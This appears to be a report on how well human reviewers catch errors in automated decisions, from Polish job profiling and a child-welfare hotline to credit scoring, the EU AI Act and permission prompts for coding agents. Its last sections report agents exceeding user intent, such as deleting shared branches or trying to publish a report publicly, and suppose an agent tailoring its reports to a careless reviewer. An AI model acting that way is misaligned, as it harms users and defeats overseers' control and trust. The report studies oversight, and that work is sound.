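Many answers did not fit the lists. For example, the 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness or a criminal record. Some caseworkers told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that for homeless people they ticked whatever seemed closest, such as "too much competition" or "health restrictions". Others asked further questions until they found a problem that was on the list. Still others made sure that the person ended up in profile III regardless of the score.

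Conditional answers also left room for judgment. Suppose the woman in the example says she would not take a minimum-wage job two hours away, but might take one nearby. The caseworker can record that she would rather stay out of work, which adds 7 points, or that she would accept such a job under certain conditions, which adds 1. The second choice lowers her total from 61 to 55 and moves her to profile II. The caseworker then accepts the computer's result, so the statistics show no override.

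Caseworkers sometimes deliberately influenced the outcome through the data they entered, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) describes three ways clerks used the system. Many treated the computer's result as final, others treated it as one part of a broader diagnosis, and some fitted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted.

The interviews show that caseworkers adjusted the answers, but not how often, so the true share of decisions in which staff departed from the program could be close to the official figure or well above it. The hidden changes weren't necessarily improvements. A caseworker could tick a worse answer for someone who seemed lazy as easily as a better one for someone who seemed deserving, and nobody reviewed the choice.

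Even an honest caseworker had less reason than a judge to disagree with the program, because two thirds of its inputs were the caseworker's own interpretation of the interview. If the caseworker ticked answers that made the person look unmotivated, and the program then placed the person in profile III, the result largely reflected the caseworker's own opinion.

Users of frontier AI can also act before there is anything to override, for example by rewording a request until they get an answer they like. An employer who counts only rejected answers will miss this and may conclude that staff accept everything.

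### A formula fitted to preset shares

Before the program assessed anyone, the ministry had decided that 20% of the unemployed should be in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III. It tried different versions of the formula on data from a pilot in 24 job centres until the results came close to those shares. In 2015, it quietly changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15% and adjusted the formula again. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur reconstructed this from internal documents and interviews with people who took part.

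Ministry officials and job-centre staff decided the questions and most of the points among themselves. A statistician joined only later, mainly to refine the questionnaire and fit the formula to the target. The ministry did not analyse what help people needed or how likely they were to find work. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) separately found that the data about the unemployed were unreliable and that the formula followed prior assumptions rather than analysis.

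Polish profiles therefore differed from bail scores, which predict an event, such as a missed court date, and can turn out to be wrong. The profiles mainly divided people according to how the ministry wanted to spend its money.

The points also reflected the ministry's views about how unemployed people ought to behave. People who said they had registered to obtain health insurance received a 4-point penalty, although the law gave that insurance to everyone who registered. When asked what they would do to improve their chances of finding work, people could answer that they would work without a contract. In its handbook, the ministry treated this answer as a sign of a good attitude, even though Polish labour law requires a written contract.

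The change of target gives a rough estimate of how many wrong profiles caseworkers let through. The ministry expected the new formula to affect the profiles of more than 10% of the unemployed, even though nothing about them had changed. If each of these people had one right profile, either the old formula or the new one got it wrong, so the two error rates must add up to more than 10%. The recorded override rates, 0.58% early on and below 4% later, add up to less than 5%. Even if every override had been correct, more than half of the errors would have remained, not counting any that caseworkers prevented by adjusting the answers.

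This calculation assumes that each person had a correct profile, which is doubtful. The law required only that help be appropriate to a person's needs. A caseworker who knew that someone was homeless had relevant information but no standard for using it to choose a profile.

Caseworkers were also unlikely to discover the ministry's targets by reviewing one person's profile at a time, because a preset share becomes visible only across thousands of people. Other institutions exposed the system. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, went to court to obtain the scoring rules. The Supreme Audit Office found that profiling could lead to discrimination, partly because the rules scored women differently from men. In 2018, the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, not a minister, should have specified which data the system could use, and the government abolished profiling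 the following year.

The Polish score therefore put its makers' aims into effect despite human review, but only through fixed rules. The same answers produced the same profile regardless of who the caseworker was or how carefully they checked, and once the rules were public, anyone could work through them. Unlike the Polish program, an AI agent with its own aims might present its work differently depending on how careful the reviewer was.

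### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

The exception in Green's survey came from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers there, called screeners here, take calls about possible child abuse or neglect. They can "screen in" a call, which sends a social worker to investigate the family, or screen it out. In August 2016, the county started giving them risk scores, and it later discovered that a technical fault had made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study how screeners behave when the score is wrong.

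For each child in a call, the program estimated the chance that the authorities would remove the child from home and the chance of another call about the child. It converted each estimate to a number from 1 to 20 and displayed only the highest number across all the children. If any child scored 18 or more for removal, the program labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in". The screener could still screen out such a call if a supervisor approved.

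The screener also had the information from the call and direct access to the county's records, which held hundreds of items about the people involved, including criminal history and earlier contact with child welfare. The program used much of the same data but showed the screener none of its inputs and no reasons for the score.

Some of the program's database queries wrongly returned zero, so the score could leave out part of a family's history that the screener could still find in the records. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones screeners had been shown. Most were the same or close, but some were far apart.

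The analysis covers 11,802 calls from before and after the program's introduction, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate. Screeners paid attention to the score. They screened in about 45% of calls in both periods, probably because the county had limited capacity for investigations, but they chose different ones. Among calls whose correct score would have been high enough for the mandatory label, the share they screened in rose from 58% to 71%.

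However, the screeners did not follow the score blindly. They screened in 66% of all the calls that the program labelled mandatory, and 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They therefore departed from 34% of all mandatory labels and 43% of the wrong ones, so they must have departed from less than 34% of the correct ones.

Screeners did better when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Calls whose correct score would have made screening in mandatory had about the same chance of being investigated whatever score was displayed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

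The two results can be compared using *d′*, the measure from the opening chapter. It is about 0.8 for scores that were too low and at least 0.24 for labels that were wrongly mandatory. Reviewer A, the good reviewer in the invented example, had a *d′* of about 3.2. Allegheny's screeners could tell wrong scores from right ones, but far from perfectly. These values are approximate, because a screener could have a good reason to investigate a family whose label was wrong, or not to investigate one whose label was right.

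The investigations provide some independent support. When screeners sent out a social worker despite a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. So the additional calls they picked out tended to be serious. As in bail, though, outcomes are missing for the families whose calls the screeners rejected, because nobody investigated them.

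This does not prove that the screeners noticed any errors. A screener who forms their own judgement from the call and the records, and gives the score only some weight, will often decide correctly when the score is wrong, without realising that it is. The children benefit either way, but a screener who doesn't notice the mistake will not report the faulty program. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the fault if the program had displayed its inputs. They also warn that workers might have trusted that summary and stopped looking at the original records.

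The study is also limited because it looks back at real decisions, and nobody assigned the wrong scores at random. The recalculated scores were also an imperfect benchmark, because information in a file, such as who the suspected perpetrator is, can change after the call. If an investigation added information that raised the recalculated score, the screener would seem to have spotted an error that was not there at the time. The researchers think such changes affected the scores much less than the false zeros did.

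### Whether it is enough to know more than the machine

Supporters of human review often say that people catch errors when they know something the machine does not. Allegheny is good evidence for this, but Polish caseworkers also knew things that their program had no way to record, and they seldom changed its results. The two workplaces differed in several ways at once:

| | Polish job centres | Allegheny hotline |
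| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | About 5 minutes per interview in late 2014 | Time to look through the records, though the study gives no figure |
| Information apart from the score | An interview, most of which went into the score | The call, and direct access to the records |
| Cost of departing from the score | A typed justification that the ministry could inspect | A supervisor's approval to screen out a "mandatory" call, and no approval to screen in a low-scoring one |

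The effort of overriding a score does not explain the difference by itself. Asking a supervisor for approval is hardly easier than typing a reason, yet Allegheny's screeners departed from about a third of the mandatory labels. Effort might explain why they did better with scores that were too low, since they could act on those without asking anyone. But when scores were too high, the only clear evidence that screeners responded was among the highest scores, many of which needed a supervisor's approval to override.

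The kind of error offers a better explanation. A false zero omits something that is still in the records, such as an earlier report about the same family. A screener who opens the file immediately sees a reason to worry. A score that is too high gives the screener no such clue. Fear of missing a child in danger would have the same effect, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study of sentencing in Maryland, where officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow those for violent offences that were mistakenly too low. They therefore seem to have corrected recommendations more readily when they were too high than when they were too low, the opposite of the screeners' pattern. Reviewers may catch more errors of the kind they already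 worry about, although two examples are weak evidence.

Bail judges also had information that the program lacked, and in the mid-Atlantic city most of them used it badly. But a judge who knows that a defendant has an out-of-state address still has to guess how that affects what the defendant will do. Allegheny's screeners could look up the correct values of data that the program had got wrong, so they could check the score's inputs without being better than the program at prediction. The Allegheny study provides little evidence about scores that the program calculated correctly but that turned out to be wrong about the child. De-Arteaga and colleagues themselves note that people are less reliable at judging forecasts than at spotting a picture of a dog that a program has labelled as a cat.

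Independent information therefore helps most when it contradicts the machine's output on something the reviewer can check directly, and when the reviewer has time to check and is free to disagree. Some of an agent's mistakes can be caught this way. If an agent reports that it has fixed a bug but the program still crashes, a developer will find out by running the program. A developer who reads only the agent's summary is closer to the Polish caseworker, whose result came largely from information they had already entered.

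Allegheny's screeners had another advantage, because they had learned to judge calls from the records alone before the county introduced the score in August 2016. That advantage may fade as people join the hotline who have always worked with the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether these newer screeners would do as well, but could not answer the question with their data.

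## Credit: what counts as a human decision

Bail judges and Polish caseworkers had to approve each result, at least formally. Credit scoring is mostly a private business, and many lenders often let a program accept or refuse applications by itself, while staff look only at cases that the program refers to them or that an applicant contests. *The value of Man in AI and Man*, a set of research slides, reports that one small-business lender in China let an AI model make all its decisions from 2021 to mid-2023. Rubber-stamping requires a reviewer, so credit is a weaker source of evidence about it than bail or welfare.

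The applications that do reach a person are also an unrepresentative sample. Applicants contest only refusals, and most never complain. If staff reversed a third of the contested refusals, nobody could infer from that how many other decisions were wrong. The lender doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid, just as a court doesn't find out what detained defendants would have done if released.

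Credit matters here for another reason. It has led the EU's highest court to rule on when a machine's output is itself the decision.

### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, sells banks and other companies scores that predict whether a consumer will pay. It bases each prediction on how a group of people with similar characteristics behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said its customers made the actual decisions.

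OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden after the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. The court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). That article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, treats this right as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest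 the decision.

The ban applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has the effects that Article 22 describes. The Court found the word "decision" broad enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. A program had made that calculation, which met the second condition. The third depended on what lenders did with the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. Because lenders drew so strongly on the score, the Court held that producing it was itself an automated decision.

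The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, because it would not have made the decision. The bank couldn't explain the score either, because it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The judgment does not outlaw credit scores. The CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), explains that the Court left the Wiesbaden judges to assess whether German law contains a valid exception. Those judges seriously doubted that it does, because the German statute regulates the use of a score but not its production.

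Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, notes that the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. That description amounts to a very low override rate for low scores, which alone does not prove rubber-stamping. The judgment therefore establishes who made the decision, but not that loan officers are bad at reviewing scores.

The Court's reasoning could apply to frontier AI, since it doesn't depend on the output being a number. Suppose an employer asks a language model to rank job applicants and interviews only the top ten. The ranking may then be the decision, even if a manager signs every rejection. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that Hamburg's data protection commissioner made a similar connection on the day of the judgment, pointing out that organisations often use AI systems to prepare decisions, as they do credit agencies. Article 22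 usually won't cover a developer's approval of a programming agent's command, because the command doesn't decide anything about a particular person.

### An explanation for the applicant

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and sent her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good. It refused to say more, citing trade secrets.

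In February 2025, the CJEU ruled that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. According to the full judgment, which is free on BAILII, the agency can't comply by simply handing over a complex formula or by describing every step of the calculation at length, because neither is concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell applicants how far different data would have changed the result, for example that two more years at the same address would have led to acceptance.

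Companies can no longer withhold information from a credit applicant just by claiming trade secrets. According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that makes this claim must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

This right in effect makes the applicant a reviewer. Someone who learns that the score used an old address can spot the mistake immediately, which a loan officer who sees only the score cannot do. Allegheny's screeners could similarly find a report that the program had missed. But the applicant can act only after the refusal, and enforcing the right may take years. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, and she was still trying to enforce that ruling when the case reached Luxembourg.

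CK's case also shows that an explanation can contradict the result it is meant to explain, which is why the words "actually applied" matter. That requirement would be harder to meet with a language model, because the explanation it generates may not describe how it reached its answer.

### Whether lenders' discretion helps

A better test of human review is whether lenders make better decisions when they can depart from the score. Costello, Down and Mehta tested this in a randomised experiment on trade credit, where a supplier lets a business customer pay later (*Machine + Man*, 2019; published in 2020 as *Machine plus man*). The 428 lenders used a platform called Credit2B, whose neural network predicted late payment and recommended a credit line for each of nearly 500,000 customers.

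The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders an on-screen slider. It started at the machine's recommendation, and lenders could move it up or down to reflect their expertise and private information. The other half saw only the recommendation, though they could still lend more or less than it suggested. The researchers then compared how each group's results changed after the slider appeared. This removes the effects of earlier differences between the groups and of changes over time that affected both.

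Departures from the recommended credit line increased 18% more among lenders with the slider. These lenders moved credit between customers without lending more overall. Their increases were on average much larger than their cuts. Their customers' later payment behaviour and credit scores improved more than those of the control group.

The improvement in credit risk came entirely from very opaque private firms, which had neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. For other firms, the researchers found no distinguishable difference. Where lenders competed for a customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but won more future orders. A supplier may reasonably accept some late payments in return for more sales, so a departure that seems wrong when judged only on credit risk may be a good business decision.

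This is good evidence that discretion can help when people have information the machine lacks. But it covers only a short period and one kind of business credit, and Costello sat on the advisory board of the company that ran the platform. The experiment compared more discretion with less, and the slider invited lenders to disagree, which the Polish software discouraged.

Tian Lu of Arizona State University found something similar in a newer field experiment with loan officers who received AI recommendations. According to *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), an ASU News interview with Lu, the officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate the recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. The encouragement may have helped officers spot bad recommendations, or it may just have made them more willing to reject any recommendation, which would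 also improve accuracy if they had been accepting too many.

In mid-2023, the Chinese lender mentioned above brought people back, and its loan officers now see the AI's recommendation when they decide. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used its loan records in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* to study when the officers added profit beyond what the AI's recommendations would have earned. The officers added more when the decision drew on soft information (impressions and knowledge that don't fit in a database) and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's.

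The strongest contrary result comes from *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car loans published in *Management Science*. It reports that an algorithm's lending decisions produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than the human process. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones. The gap was larger at thresholds where staff had more to gain from approving a loan. Earlier slides on *Rise of the Machines* cite research showing that loan officers have incentives to manipulate the data to get applications approved. Polish caseworkers could also change an outcome through the answers they entered.

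The car-loan experiment compared people with a machine, so it did not test how well people review a machine's recommendations. Older studies have mixed results even on ordinary discretion. Costello and colleagues cite one in which discretion helped to predict defaults and another in which loans approved on discretion performed no differently from the rest.

This evidence is thin. Two of the four newer studies concern credit to businesses, one tested replacement instead of review, and this report gives no figures for Lu's finding. Most importantly, profits and late payments measure whether discretion helped on balance, not how many wrong recommendations the loan officers caught.

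### What Article 14 can demand

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight compulsory for "high-risk" systems. Under Article 14, the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must design it so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its capabilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
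- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

These are mostly powers and opportunities. An overseer could have all of them and still miss most errors.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to explicitly name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one it mentions. They find no clear reason for this in the legislative history. The European Parliament had referred to experiments on the subject, but the final text omits that reference and gives little explanation.

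They also criticise how the Act divides responsibility. Article 14 requires only the provider to make awareness of the bias possible, but the bias arises in the workplace of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but it can't give a caseworker more than five minutes per interview or protect her from a supervisor who dislikes overrides.

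Enforcement would also be difficult. To prove that automation bias affected a decision, an authority would have to establish what an unbiased overseer would have decided, which is often impossible. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on automation bias, and that both providers and deployers be responsible for it. That would help, but awareness is a modest goal. Many Polish caseworkers were already critical of their program and still did not change its results.

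The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published a paper on the same problem. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, a standard missing from the policies that Green surveyed. Its list of mistaken assumptions includes these:

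- The system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected.
- It will hand control to a person when a case is unusual.
- Automation does not influence human judgment.
- A decision is not automated if a person supervises the system.
- The person has the authority to decide.
- People and machines work better together.

The support for these warnings varies. The EDPS bases its warning about the influence of automation on an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their experience. Its example for supervision is police in Durham, England, who frequently followed a tool that predicted reoffending, but frequent agreement alone is weak evidence of automation bias. The trade-credit experiment only partly supports the last assumption, since extra discretion improved credit risk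 for very opaque firms but not for others.

The EDPS recommends that when people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume the system is deciding by itself and design oversight accordingly. This resembles the reasoning in SCHUFA, although the EDPS stresses that it is not interpreting the law. It also recommends that systems show how confident they are and give a clear rationale. Providing a rationale needs testing before anyone relies on it, because in some of the studies Green cites, explanations increased trust in wrong outputs as well as right ones.

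### Which systems Article 14 covers

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses, including evaluating individuals' creditworthiness or setting their credit scores, and assessing whether people qualify for essential public benefits. It does not cover financial fraud detection or trade credit between companies. The Act's recitals exclude programs that only execute rules written by people, so a simple points checklist may fall outside the Act.

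Lenders don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply to the Annex III uses from August 2026, but amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new date is 2 December 2027 for these uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices.

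General-purpose models come under a separate chapter of the Act. Their providers must document the models, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classifies as posing systemic risk, must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. None of these duties requires a person to review a model's individual answers or actions.

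Article 14 applies to a product built on such a model if its intended purpose is a high-risk use. A company that sells a language-model product for assessing consumers' creditworthiness must design it so that people can oversee it. A bank that uses a general chatbot for that purpose takes on the provider's duties. Fixing bugs in an online shop is not a listed high-risk use, so Article 14 does not require anyone to approve the commands of a programming agent that does this. If the same agent writes a bank's credit-scoring software, the article covers the finished scoring system but not the steps the agent took to write it.

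## Permission prompts: many small decisions at speed

The AI Act does not require anyone to approve the commands of an agent that repairs an online shop, but Claude Code used permission prompts, each of which asked the user to approve one action before the agent carried it out. A bail judge decides about one defendant before moving to the next case, while a developer may answer dozens of prompts within one piece of work. Most of the data on how developers answer come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code.

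### What the prompt asks

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to find out why an online shop's checkout page crashes. The agent can read and search the project's files without asking. In Manual mode, it stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*. A shell command is a text instruction to the computer, which can do anything from listing a folder to deleting a database. The developer sees the command and can allow it, refuse it, or tell the program not to ask again.

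Dangerous commands often look ordinary. Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its agents went further than the user intended. In one example adapted from that log, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are separate versions of a project's code. The agent prepared to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own machine. In another, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague. To catch either command, the developer has to remember what they asked for and notice that the command does something else.

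*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how often an agent could ask for permission. It collected logs of almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. About two thirds of the sessions came from Claude Code and the rest from similar agents. The developers gave about 229,000 instructions and the agents took 2 million actions, or roughly nine per instruction and 110 per session. More than 45% of the actions were shell commands, so an average session contained about 50 commands. A few very long sessions probably pull that average up, and not every command would trigger a prompt.

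### A 97% approval rate

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. In March it had reported 93%. The company thinks many people approve the prompts by reflex, a problem it calls approval fatigue.

An override rate of 3% can't show this if dangerous commands are rare, and Anthropic itself says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

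People's settings are better evidence that they were tired of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of the rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python program allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. About 62% of users had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

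These shortcuts also affect the 97% figure, which covers only the prompts that people still saw. It excludes developers who have exempted everything. Those who have exempted only routine commands see a riskier set of prompts, and might refuse more of them.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so an approval could do no damage.

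The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a second AI model judges the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other let through, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
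| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People are most useful as a second check if they catch what the machine misses. These testers stopped 15% of the commands that auto mode caught but only 5% of those it missed. Adding their decisions to auto mode's would have stopped six more commands out of 1,053.

The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Judging by the open-source logs, an agent that asked about every shell command would reach 50 prompts in an average session.

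With this many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points, so it is solid evidence that these people, in this setting, approved most of the commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous. It is less certain that developers do the same at work. Having no project of their own to lose probably made the testers less careful, but knowing that they were being watched may have made them more careful.

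The testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands and let through about six in seven. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include their false-alarm rate, the share of harmless commands they refused. If that was also 13.6%, they were rubber-stamping. If it was 3%, the rate at which ordinary users refuse prompts in general, their *d′* was about 0.8, close to that of Allegheny's screeners when the displayed score was too low. That would mean the testers were paying some attention.

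The missing rate matters even more for explaining the decline during a session. Testers who had seen 50 prompts may have stopped reading them, which would lower *d′*, or they may have kept reading but become more willing to approve them regardless of content, which could leave *d′* unchanged.

The decline could also come from differences between the testers. Anthropic does not say how many of them reached 50 prompts, or whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts in the same time, so the group that saw the dangerous command late may have included more careless people from the start. A cleaner design would give everyone the same work and randomly assign the dangerous command to come fifth or sixtieth.

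Anthropic published the study to justify making auto mode the default, and the company has a commercial interest in fewer prompts. It reports that auto-mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more code changes. Before the results came out, Anthropic's Cat Wu said at a conference that with auto mode the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer", according to the developer Simon Willison. However, the result reflects badly on a safeguard that Anthropic itself had shipped as the default.

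No one outside Anthropic appears to have repeated the experiment. Much of the coverage, including Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026), reports the company's figures without an independent test.

Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with auto-mode sessions from real use in May and June 2026, looking only at those its safety system had flagged. An AI model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Among the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained an action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode the figure was 2.4%. These results add some support from real work, but they are weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have had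 riskier projects, and flagged sessions aren't typical.

Auto mode's 89% also depends on the kind of danger. In March, an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an outside stress test that used deliberately ambiguous instructions, reportedly found a far higher miss rate. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The August study suggests that few people are that careful, at least under test conditions.

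### Why the testers missed it

Repetition within a session can explain only part of the result. Testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before it could have tired them much. They may already have been in the habit of approving prompts if they had answered similar ones in other work.

The rarity of dangerous commands probably contributed. Each tester saw only one planted command, so approving without reading saved time and was almost always the right answer. But the study did not vary how often dangerous commands appeared. Comparing a group that sees one every ten prompts with a group that sees one every hundred would show how much rarity matters.

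A prompt also interrupts other work. For a judge setting bail or a screener at a child-welfare hotline, making the decision is the task at hand. A developer who gets a prompt is thinking about why the checkout page crashes, and the quickest way back to that problem is to press the approve key.

The agent's speed is a less likely cause, because the agent waits for an answer. Testers could have studied the command for ten minutes, though the vendor's terms may have encouraged them to finish quickly.

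Some testers may not have understood the command. Anthropic calls the planted commands clearly dangerous, but the danger is clear only to someone who knows what the commands do. A tester without that knowledge would not fit the opening chapter's definition of automation bias unless the role required the knowledge. Asking the testers afterwards to explain the command would have shown how many had not read it and how many had read it without seeing the problem.

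The experiment does not separate these causes, which matter in different settings. If interruption was the main cause, the finding should apply to an office worker whose assistant keeps asking for permission, but less to a security team that reviews commands all day. If repetition was the main cause, the security team might do worst of all. The burden of saying no probably deterred Polish caseworkers, but it explains little here because refusing a command takes only a keystroke.

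### Plans and single commands

Claude Code sometimes presents a written plan for approval before it starts. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The company takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely.

The two percentages don't prove this, though it may be true. A developer who rejects a plan often just wants something done differently, for example with another database or fewer files. Most plans probably contain something a developer would want to change, while most commands are harmless steps that nobody would. The formula for the override rate therefore implies that a reviewer who is equally careful with both will reject far more plans. Comparing detection would require planting the same dangerous step in plans and in single commands.

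Even so, given this contrast, general passivity probably doesn't explain the 97%. Developers in the open-source logs also often objected to finished work. Baumann and colleagues used an AI model to classify the developers' messages and found that about 46% of instructions led to a correction, a rejection or a report of a failure. People seem willing to disagree with an agent when they can see what it is trying to do or what it has produced, but a single command doesn't show them either.

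Reviewing a plan rather than each step has advantages. The developer sees the plan before work starts, can compare its purpose with their own, and can approve many steps with one decision. But a plan cannot cover steps that the agent improvises later. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode stopped the attempt. A developer reviewing the upload plan would have had no reason to object, because the agent turned to the public site only after the upload failed.

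A reviewer could also look at what a command would change. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes first running the command in an isolated copy of the project and writing a short report of its effects. In one of its test cases, the user asked the agent to deploy a project by running a particular tool. Auto mode allowed the command, which was exactly what the user had requested, but the tool also replaced the project's source code with a comment. In another, a routine database update deleted three tables. Neither problem was visible in the text of the commands, but the reports showed the overwritten file and a database that had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes.

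These reports had a median size of 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the full record of what the command had done. A person could read a report of that length, about 150 words, in under a minute. But the tests used an automated approver, so they don't show that people would read the reports or act on them. The isolated copy also has to resemble the real system closely enough for the damage to appear there.

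### Approving less and interrupting more

Developers can also supervise an agent by letting it run and stopping it when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it work without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that had risen to more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn starts with the user's instruction and ends when the agent stops.

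Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users watch and step in when needed. The company concludes that regulators should ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene, rather than require approval of every action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a less favourable interpretation of the same figures, stressing that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. Both interpretations fit the data, since interruptions nearly doubled but experienced users still let more than 90% of turns run to the end.

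The increase may not reflect closer supervision. Experienced users probably give the agent harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and harder tasks go wrong more often. Most interruptions are also not about danger. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason, and the most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the five most common reasons was to prevent damage, although a correction can have that effect.

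Like an override rate, an interruption rate is a poor measure of what people miss. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions could mean that the agent needed less help, that people paid less attention, or both.

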